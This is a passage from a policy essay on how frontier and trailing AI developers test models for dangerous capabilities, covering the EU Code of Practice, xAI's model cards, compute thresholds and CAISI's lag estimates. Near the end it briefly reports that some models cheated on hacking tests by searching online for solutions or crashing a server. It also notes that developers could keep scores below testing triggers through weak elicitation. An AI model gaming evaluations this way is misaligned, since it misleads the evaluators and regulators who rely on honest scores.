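Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break from the practices of other major developers. He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called the episode "completely irresponsible" and said that his objection was not about competition, as Al-Sibai reported for Futurism. Both men worked for xAI's rivals, but xAI itself had promised at a summit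 in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose what its models could do and to be open about its risk assessments.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had run dangerous capability tests on Grok 4. He did not include the results, and xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card existed.

xAI could hardly have defended itself by saying that it lagged, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about trailing developers. It does show that outsiders cannot tell an unpublished test from a missing one. A common testing standard would therefore have to cover publication too. The existing norm was already rather loose, since Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing the accompanying reports.

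### What xAI has published since

xAI published a safety report the following month, so in this case the company that had broken the norm moved towards it. The contents of xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) help both sides of the argument about testing. With the safeguards removed, two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI said that it had added filters against biological weapons because of the model's strong capabilities in biology, and similar filters for chemistry.

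The results had therefore influenced a decision on safeguards, as premise 4 requires. But the biology tests were light, using only the text questions from existing benchmarks. Although a very high score was enough to cause concern, a low score would have been much weaker evidence that xAI's model was safe.

In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) described testing largely similar to Grok 4's. At the end of December, xAI (2025) updated its safety framework and said that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI, which made publishing a framework a legal requirement.

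The next card, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026), made the argument for lighter testing almost explicitly. It reported results on five public multiple-choice benchmarks for biology and chemistry and one benchmark for hacking. The model solved 53% of the hacking challenges. Because this did not exceed the frontier, xAI concluded that the model did not substantially increase the risk from cyberattacks. Outside evaluators received an early version, but xAI describes their work as testing refusals and deceptive behaviour, not dangerous capabilities.

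The same card's introduction describes Grok 4.20's performance as state-of-the-art. The two claims concern different abilities, so both may be true. Still, a company that can choose its benchmarks has some freedom to present its model as leading when marketing it and as behind the frontier when assessing its risks.

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June requires the company to evaluate a model before releasing it to the public. The company promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it may run smaller ones in between, for instance when it updates a model. Full assessments look infrequent compared with its releases. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. At that pace, the company would release about ten flagship models a year, and most of them could get only the smaller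 assessment.

The Grok 4.6 card is the most thorough in some respects. SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model and says they corroborated the company's own findings on cyber capabilities. The card reports no outside testing of biology capabilities and no biology study with human participants. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, and SpaceXAI judged its knowledge of biology and chemistry to be below the company's safety thresholds. Readers cannot check this judgement against the June framework, which mentions thresholds but gives no scores for them.

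A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) took the more cautious approach of treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. One of them, Terra, is a cheaper model that scored 1578 on Artificial Analysis' test of office work, well below Grok 4.6's 1753. That test doesn't measure skill in biology, and the companies define their thresholds differently, so SpaceXAI may not be wrong. But if every developer ran the leaders' tests and then applied its own threshold, two equally dangerous models could still end up with very different safeguards.

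SpaceXAI claimed record scores for Grok 4.7 at blocking malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). The cybersecurity benchmark, HackerBench, is SpaceXAI's own. These scores measure the model's safeguards, and a model that refuses nearly every malicious request can still be very capable of harm once someone gets past the refusals.

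### Small developers and scarce testers

The burden on small developers and the shortage of testers both count against a common standard. SpaceXAI cannot claim to be too small, because its parent company listed its shares in June in the biggest initial public offering on record, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Testing is a real burden for a company that trains a modest model for a few million dollars, but a government or an industry fund could pay for it without lowering the standard. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and prepare a company for later regulation, but these benefits do little to help a firm that cannot afford the tests now.

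Money does less to solve the shortage of testers. Expert-built tests can take two weeks per model. SpaceXAI released three models over about eleven weeks last summer, so testing them all this way would have occupied a team for more than half of that time. Ten developers releasing models at the same pace would need about six teams. That is a lot of biological weapons specialists to find, though a permanent duty to test would give more people a reason to enter the field.

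Developers could save some of this time by testing fully only when they build a new base model, the version that comes out of the first phase of training. Deutscher notes that companies often reuse a base model across several releases. However, a developer that did this could reach the frontier without full testing. SpaceXAI returned to the frontier with Grok 4.6, which it made by training the Grok 4.5 family further.

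The shortage of specialists is most serious for trials with human participants, but a common standard could require these periodically rather than for each release, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. A wealthy developer behind the frontier has a much weaker excuse for skipping the rest of the standard. Its own staff can test a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, put real effort into elicitation and publish the results, without taking outside specialists away from the leaders' models.

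## The case for testing that rises with a model's capability

A middle position bases the amount of testing on what a model can do, regardless of who built it or how many better models exist. Every developer would run cheap automated tests on each new model. If the model reached a preset score in a dangerous domain, the developer would run more expensive tests in that domain. If those results were also worrying, it would bring in outside testers or run a study with human participants. Meta already does something similar when it skips its harder cyber tests for models that solve too few simple hacking challenges.

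Under stepped testing, developers don't spend two weeks of a virologist's time on a model with little virology knowledge, but they must still run the cheap tests even if a better model exists. This approach conflicts with the marginal-risk argument when a model is capable enough to trigger further testing but weaker than others on the market. A developer relying on marginal risk would stop testing in that case, while stepped testing requires it to continue.

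With a fixed trigger, a developer also doesn't need to know its competitors' scores, which can be badly wrong, as SpaceXAI's two sets of CyberGym results showed. But a dangerous model that scores low on the cheap tests will never get the tests that could reveal the danger.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote, covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. The duties behind the Code are mandatory, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the Commission has not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models and points companies to the Code instead.

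Under the chapter, companies run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be fully automated, throughout a model's life. A company runs one when, for example, training reaches a set amount of compute, development enters a new stage, users get wider access or the model gets a new tool. Depending on the results, the company may have to test more broadly or deeply, or begin the full process.

In the full process, the company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Testers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as skilfully as the relevant attackers could. Under the chapter, 20 business days counts as long enough for most evaluations. Qualified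 outsiders normally have to test the model too.

A company must complete this full process before release, even if its model scored low on the lighter evaluations, but it can reuse earlier work that still applies. So the lighter evaluations are extra checks during development.

The reductions come from another rule, which covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. According to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, the developer of such a model can skip the independent outside evaluation and does not have to give outside researchers free access after release. The developer also does not have to publish summaries of its report on the model and, if the model qualifies for every risk, can skip the six-monthly updates to that report.

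The company's own testing stays. The rule mainly saves outside testers, who are the scarcest resource.

### Which models can serve as the reference

A model can serve as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk under three conditions:

1. It has "been placed on the market before the publication of this Chapter", which was on 10 July 2025. Otherwise, it must have completed the full process with its risks found acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report.
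2. The company has "sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics", such as its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are "no other reasonable grounds to believe" that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The company foresees no "materially different systemic risk scenario" for it.
2. Its scores on lightweight benchmarks, both general and specific to the risk, "are all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's. The company may disregard minor improvements that do not materially increase the risk.
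3. There are "no known differences" in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and no other reason to think it has increased.

The visibility condition makes it very difficult for a trailing developer to use a competitor's closed model as the reference. Under the appendix, visibility is assumed "for all models developed by the Signatory itself" and when a company has everything it would need to put the other model through the full process, "including the model parameters". Nobody outside OpenAI and its partners has the parameters of GPT-6 Astra.

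The wording leaves a little room for a company to try to prove that it has enough visibility even where the appendix does not assume it. The appendix also calls for a wider safety margin when a company lacks information about the reference model, which suggests that the drafters expected some gaps. But the company would still need to know about the competitor's architecture and safeguards. Leading developers largely keep those details confidential, so in practice a trailing developer can use a competitor's closed model as its reference only if the competitor helps.

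An open-weight model is more promising. Mistral's Large 4 scored below Ergo on all three benchmarks compared earlier, so Ergo might serve as its reference. Mistral would also need both models' scores on tests for each risk, and enough information about how Amazon trained Ergo. Ergo would qualify only if Amazon had put it through the full process and sent the AI Office its report. An open model released since July 2025 does not qualify if its developer never filed a report.

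A developer always has access to its own earlier models, but a new flagship usually outperforms the old one and so fails the benchmark condition. This route suits smaller, cheaper versions of a model the company has already tested. It is little help to a trailing developer whose models are improving as it catches up.

The chapter is more lenient about theft. It exempts a company from its security rules for any model less capable than at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief could download the better one instead. This is the marginal-risk argument, but the chapter applies it to securing a model, and only where the stronger model is open.

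Relying on someone else's model also carries a risk for the developer. If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because new evidence shows it to be dangerous, the developer has six months to find another or complete all the testing it skipped.

### Microsoft's two stages

Microsoft comes closer to pure stepped testing, because a weak result at the first stage ends the process. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which replaced the 2025 version, the company starts with general benchmarks it calls leading indicators. They cover reasoning, science and mathematics, long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy and tool use, and software engineering. None directly tests whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. Microsoft considers general abilities the most useful early sign of dangerous ones for now, and intends to move to more direct tests as those tests improve.

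The company runs the benchmarks during and after the first phase of training, after further training and before deployment, and then at least every six months. Any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment. Testers put serious effort into eliciting the model's capabilities, bring in qualified outsiders where appropriate, and rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model with a high or critical rating needs further review and stronger safeguards before release.

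Microsoft gives no threshold score at which a model counts as having frontier capabilities. If the threshold depends on how good the best models are, it rises whenever they improve, and the process ends up exempting trailing models from full testing. The choice of benchmarks could have the same effect. Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, so it has to keep switching to harder ones. A model that would have scored 60% on last year's set might score 30% on this year's and be no less dangerous. Microsoft would have to lower the threshold score with each switch to keep it at the same level of capability.

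General benchmarks can also miss a model with one unusual strength, such as the genome models that scientists used to design viruses. The EU's reference-model rule is better here because it also requires benchmarks for the specific risk. Automated biology and hacking tests take only days, so companies seem to have little reason to leave them out of the first stage.

### Compute and revenue thresholds

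Lawmakers have mostly used size to decide which developers have duties at all. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue test. New York adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds when it amended its RAISE Act with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

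| Who the law covers | Training compute | Annual revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | No test | Assess and reduce systemic risks, for instance by following the Code |
| California and New York: all frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | No test | Publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents |
| California and New York: large frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million, including affiliates | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise risk assessments |

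Neither state requires a particular dangerous capability test. A large developer has to describe how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and then follow that description. It could choose to describe testing that increases with a model's capability.

California's legislators said they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but they accepted that models behind the frontier might later pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Both states exclude risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of broadly trained model that underlies a chatbot. A developer therefore can't claim the exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers.

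#### What a compute threshold misses

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's line. The formula doesn't account for data quality, so another developer might train a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of poor data, use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and cross every line in the table with a worse model.

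Better training methods have the same effect. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2026. It would then fall below the threshold despite being just as capable. Thresholds based on training compute also leave out the compute a model uses while answering, so a small model that reasons for a long time can perform better than its training compute suggests.

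Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, takes even less computation. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens this way takes 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the American threshold. New York's original law would have covered the small model if the larger one was a frontier model. The amended law dropped that provision, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

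As a backstop, Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* allows the Commission to classify a model by its capabilities or impact, regardless of how much compute it used. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But someone first has to notice what the model can do, and that may not happen until after release if its developer ran no tests.

In the other direction, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations catches more and more models that are far from the frontier. The Code's chairs drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets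 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

The chairs also wanted companies to be able to contest the presumption quickly. A successful challenge could help a trailing developer much more than the reference-model rule, because the chapter does not apply at all to a model without systemic risk. But a model's rank would matter again, because the chairs understand systemic risk as specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

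Compute is still useful as a first filter. A developer can calculate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it more easily than a claim about what a model can do. It works well for deciding who has to publish a framework or file reports, but poorly for deciding who runs a few days of automated tests, because those tests cost so little and some of the models most worth checking fall below the compute threshold.

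### One model, step by step

Suppose a small company has built the 100-billion-parameter model above and follows a stepped procedure even though the model falls below every threshold in the table. All the triggers and results here are invented.

| Step | Test | Trigger | Result | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated hacking challenges | 60% solved | 35% | Cyber testing stops |
| 1 | Automated biology questions | 40% correct | 52% | Go to step 2 |
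| 2 | Laboratory problems written by experts | Half the experts' score | 70% of the experts' score | Go to step 3 |
| 3 | Novices with the model compared with novices using the internet | 5 points more success | 7 points more | Add safeguards |

The company pays for expert-built tests in biology but not in cybersecurity. It might also stop after step 2 and add filters, which would probably be cheaper than running step 3. If 5% of the internet group and 12% of the group with the model succeed, a study needs about 500 participants to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

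Now suppose the biology trigger is 60%. The model scores 52%, so testing stops after a few days and the company releases the model without filters. The company has followed the rules, but nobody finds out that the model makes novices more than twice as likely to succeed.

The score that triggers full testing should depend on how far the quick test can underestimate a model. If models become dangerous at a score of 55% when testers elicit them thoroughly, and quick tests with simple prompts can come out 15 points too low, the trigger should be 40%. A trigger of 60% would let models skip full testing even if they could score almost 75% with thorough elicitation.

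The lower trigger costs more. For example, trailing developers might release 20 models in a year, with step 2 costing $300,000 per model. A 40% trigger might send eight of them to step 2, including two dangerous models, while a 60% trigger might send two, including one dangerous model. Raising the trigger would then save $1.8 million and miss one dangerous model. In the earlier example, safeguards would prevent $100 million of harm if no other model existed. If 95% of that harm would happen anyway, safeguards on the missed model would have prevented $5 million of harm, so the lower trigger is worth its cost. If 99% would happen anyway, they would have prevented only $1 million, which is less than the higher trigger saves.

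So marginal risk still matters under stepped testing when setting the trigger for all developers, but an individual developer can't use it to excuse its own model.

A trigger can also be too low to be useful. Grok 4 far outscored human experts on the virology test that xAI used in 2025. A trigger at the experts' level would probably send most large recent models to step 2, so the procedure would save little work.

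Developers also have a reason to keep their scores below the trigger, which they can do by putting little effort into elicitation. The EU's rules offer some protection. A company that claims its model is similarly safe or safer has to take its benchmark scores from state-of-the-art evaluations. Its report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see how the model behaved. A stepped rule would need a similar check on the step 1 tests, since a company that stops there has no other evidence to offer.

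### Testing by governments or a shared body

Small developers could run the automated tests themselves and leave the rest to a public institute or an industry-funded body. Experts would write the tasks once and use them on many models, which would save much work. Running every model with the same software would also make the scores comparable. For weapons-related tests, a government may have knowledge that no company can get.

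Signatories of the EU's Code recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help with the outside evaluation, and the Office "may provide support or resources" but is not obliged to.

The Office has a lot of power but few staff. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Code's chairs had recommended expanding the Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

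If four people need 20 business days to test one model for one risk, a staff of 36 could form nine teams and do about 99 evaluations a year, or 11 per team, provided they did nothing else. That would cover about 25 models if each needs testing for all four of the Code's risks. Three developers releasing flagship models as fast as SpaceXAI did last summer would need more than the whole year's capacity.

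Stepped testing makes the workload much more manageable. In the example above, eight of the 20 models needed expert-built biology tests, which nine teams could finish within a month.

A regulator may not be the best body to do this work. A company that asks the AI Office to test its model gives the results to an organisation that can fine it. The UK's AI Security Institute has no regulations to enforce, so a developer has less to fear from it. The Code's chairs also praise the Institute's recruitment, which relies on headhunting and salaries that are unusually high for government to attract people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

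An international body is further off. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the EU had backed a proposal, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 other countries, for a body to monitor AI safety. The US opposes this kind of international regulation, and monitoring AI safety would not necessarily include testing models.

A shared body would also have to decide who pays. It could charge a company like Amazon the full cost and test a small developer's model for free.

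## How a developer can show that its model lags

Premise 1 of the argument for lighter testing is that a model is less capable at the harmful task in question than models people can already use. A developer can support this only with measurements, and different ways of measuring lag produce very different estimates. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government testing body, estimated that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's open-weight model V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own benchmark results had made it look about two months behind.

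### From test scores to months

CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and that chance rises towards 100% as the model's ability increases.

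CAISI takes data on which models solved which tasks and estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that fit the data best. Because the method accounts for task difficulty, it can compare models that took partly different tests without penalizing those that took harder ones.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. The difference in their success rates depends on how hard the task is.

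| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same difference in ability produces a score gap of 51 percentage points on hard tasks and 9 on easy ones, so a developer can make its lag look small by using easy tests.

Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 points, give or take 40, and GPT-5.5's odds are between 11 and 18 times as high. Random error therefore can't explain why one estimate is two months and the other is eight.

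To convert the score into a lag in months, CAISI looked for an older frontier model with similar ability. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about eight months before V4 came out. This lag measures how long DeepSeek took to match GPT-5. Estimating how long it will take to match GPT-5.5 requires a forecast.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Using its own index of general ability, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model was significantly better. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

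### Why DeepSeek's results and CAISI's differ

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks, and estimated its score on the hacking benchmark from part of the test. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (software, non-public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
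| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 by an average of 35 points on the first three benchmarks and only 4 points on the other six. Judged on those six alone, V4 would seem about as good as Opus 4.6, which was less than three months older. CAISI found that V4 also looked about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report.

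The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of those scores. DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gave a longer lag, putting the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier in reasoning. It also described V4 as slightly worse than the leading closed models at agent tasks.

#### Choosing the benchmarks

A developer that chooses which results to publish can produce a misleading average from accurate scores. Suppose two models have the same average score across 30 benchmarks, but the difference between their scores on each benchmark has a standard deviation of 5 points. If one developer publishes only its ten best comparisons, its model will appear to lead by about 5 points. CAISI guarded against this by committing to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

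DeepSeek was promoting a new model, so it had an incentive to prefer tests that made its lag look short. A developer that wants to skip full testing has the opposite incentive, so a regulator judging its claim to lag should worry more about tests that make the model look weak.

#### Contamination

Contamination means that a model has seen the test questions, or something close to them, during training, so it may recall an answer without being able to solve a similar new problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring this by pairing each public task with a private one of the same kind and subtracting the private score from the public score. It describes a study of 20 models in which some public scores were up to 16 points higher than the scores on matched tasks. The study did not cover large coding projects, and imperfect matching can produce a gap by itself.

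*How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a pattern much like CAISI's. Open models were about 8–10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Contamination would explain the difference, but so might the subject matter, because the gap was widest in reasoning and all the reasoning benchmarks were private.

Other evidence suggests that developers behind the frontier are not especially prone to contamination. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, while open-source models scored 3.8 points higher. *MCP-Atlas* treats such gaps as a reason to investigate further, since the two sets may differ slightly in difficulty. *GIM* (2026) compared public and private ability estimates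 for 47 model configurations and found a correlation of about 0.97, with no model's score clearly inflated by the public questions. However, models finished before the public questions were released could not have trained on them.

V4's software results look most like contamination. GPT-5.5 led by 7 points on the public benchmark and by 34 on the private one. If all the tasks in each benchmark were equally hard, those gaps would equal about 70 and 260 points on CAISI's ability scale, so easy questions alone don't explain V4's high score on the public test. But the largest gap in the table is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. DeepSeek had not reported a result on it, so selective reporting explains that part of the disagreement better than contamination does. DeepSeek may also have put less work into hacking than into mathematics.

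#### Criticism of CAISI's estimate

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) object that most of V4's deficit comes from three benchmarks, each of which has a problem. CAISI ran only part of the hacking benchmark and extrapolated the rest, outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Brand, who wrote most of that criticism, points out that Epoch's index has shown a gap of roughly 3–7 months since early 2025.

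The objection is more serious because of how CAISI weighted the benchmarks. It gave each of five domains equal weight and split that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, and PortBench was one of two in software, so these three benchmarks carried half the total weight. The extrapolated hacking score alone carried a fifth.

However, dropping them would not give a better answer. Every model in the table scored at least 90% on all three mathematics benchmarks, so those benchmarks show very little about which model is most capable. PortBench has to be private to work. The extrapolated score is the weakest of the three, because CAISI had only part of one test to measure V4's cyber ability, which matters more to a dangerous capability assessment than its mathematics.

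Brand's co-author Nathan Lambert also finds the benchmarks imperfect, but he thinks closed models have a larger real lead than Brand believes. People can therefore accept the same criticisms of a test and still draw opposite conclusions about the lag.

### The lag in a dangerous domain

A regulator deciding whether a developer can skip cyber testing needs to know how far its model lags in cyber ability, which a general index may not show. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) measured overall and cyber ability separately for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model six months older, but its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

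Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 ranked roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Anyone who had relied on Z.ai's published results would have overestimated the model's software skills. They would also have learned nothing about its hacking ability, because Z.ai had published no cyber results.

The two-month difference between overall and cyber lag should not carry too much weight. Frontier models are released at intervals, and Opus 4.6 came out only eight weeks after GPT-5.2, so a small change in measured ability could have made the two lags equal. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in what models can do. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while GPT-5.5, released less than two months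 earlier, scored 41%.

In other cases the cyber gap has been wider than the general one. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it nearly matched GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge (89.3% to 89.8%) but fell well behind on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges (40.0% to 73.5%). In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of open models in cyber at 6–7 months, longer than the four months Epoch had found for general ability earlier in the year. So a regulator cannot estimate the cyber lag just by moving the general lag up or down a couple of months.

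V4's science results are another warning, because they show that a model can be eight months behind overall but less than three months behind in science. V4's overall score was 199 points below Opus 4.6's, so its odds of success on a given task were roughly a third of that model's. On the two science benchmarks, V4 was within two points of Opus 4.6, ahead on one and behind on the other. These benchmarks don't measure help with biological weapons, but they are closer to it than a test of translating software between programming languages.

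CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included sensitive biological questions. CAISI tested whether the model would answer and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models. This result helps evaluate the model's safeguards, but it does not show how far the model lags in biology.

#### Kimi K3 and the headlines

The debate over Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July shows how quickly people can draw conclusions from general rankings. A day after Moonshot announced the model, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the eight-month estimate for DeepSeek with Kimi's strong results and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a lag of about 1.5 months on Artificial Analysis' index and about 5 months on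 Epoch's, using a preliminary score.

The two indexes measure different things. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, while Epoch estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker by yaroslavvb that also uses the Artificial Analysis index, put V4 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. CAISI put V4 eight months behind and GLM-5.2 six.

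Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 found none for cyber, biology or chemistry among them. Within a week of the announcement, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model was well below the most recent frontier models at hacking. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that describing the gap with a single number obscures which capabilities a model has.

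A general index can hide a model's unusual strengths because it averages across domains. Suppose a model is 400 points behind the frontier in four domains and level with it in a fifth. If the domains are weighted equally, the index will put the model about 320 points behind. The developer could report that figure accurately even if the fifth domain is the one that matters.

### Errors that make a lag look longer or shorter

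Even a test of the right domain can give the wrong lag if its setup brings out more of one model's ability than another's. CAISI gave all models the same simple agent software and the same token budget for each benchmark. This makes the comparison fairer, but Brand argues that models do better with the tools their developers trained them to use. He contrasts benchmark results suggesting that current models can't port software with the real port of Bun, a JavaScript tool, to a new language, which took about a million lines of changes.

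Better tools could change the measured lag by months. If they raised V4's success on a typical task from 50% to 70%, its odds of success would rise from 1 to 2.3, a gain of about 147 points. American models gained roughly 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so V4's lag would shrink by two or three months if GPT-5.5 gained nothing from better tools. If GPT-5.5 gained more than V4 did, the lag would grow. A trailing developer probably knows how to get the best from its own model and has much less practice with its competitors' models. This would make the lag look too short, unless the developer held back when testing its own model to win an exemption.

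Small details of the test setup can also affect a model's score. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Evaluators who rent a model from an outside hosting company may get a slightly faulty version, and *How far behind are open models?* names this as a possible reason for the long lag on private benchmarks. CAISI avoided this problem by running the Chinese models on its own servers, and it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark.

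Scores can also be too high because a model cheated. CAISI found models searching the internet for solutions to hacking challenges, and others crashing a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. If a competitor's model cheated and the trailing developer's did not, the lag would look longer than it is. Testers have to read transcripts to detect cheating, which takes longer than recording the final score.

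#### Refusals

A lag looks too short when a competitor's model refuses tasks, as in SpaceXAI's July results for CyberGym, and too long when the trailing model refuses them.

For its tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used versions of the American models without their outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. It left in place the refusals developers had trained into the models, so some scores may still be too low. GLM-5.2's exploit score probably isn't too low for this reason, because the model never refused in a separate check on ten of the exploit tasks.

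A trailing developer usually cannot repeat this comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI let CAISI test versions without these safeguards, but they have little reason to give a competitor the same access. The trailing developer can still use the two imperfect methods SpaceXAI tried, or run an open-weight model itself if a strong enough one exists. None of these is as good as having one outside tester run both models.

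#### The testers' interests

CAISI is part of NIST, a standards agency within the US Commerce Department, and the department wants American companies to lead. When NIST announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made it clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI may therefore find it easier to report a long lag for Chinese models than a short one.

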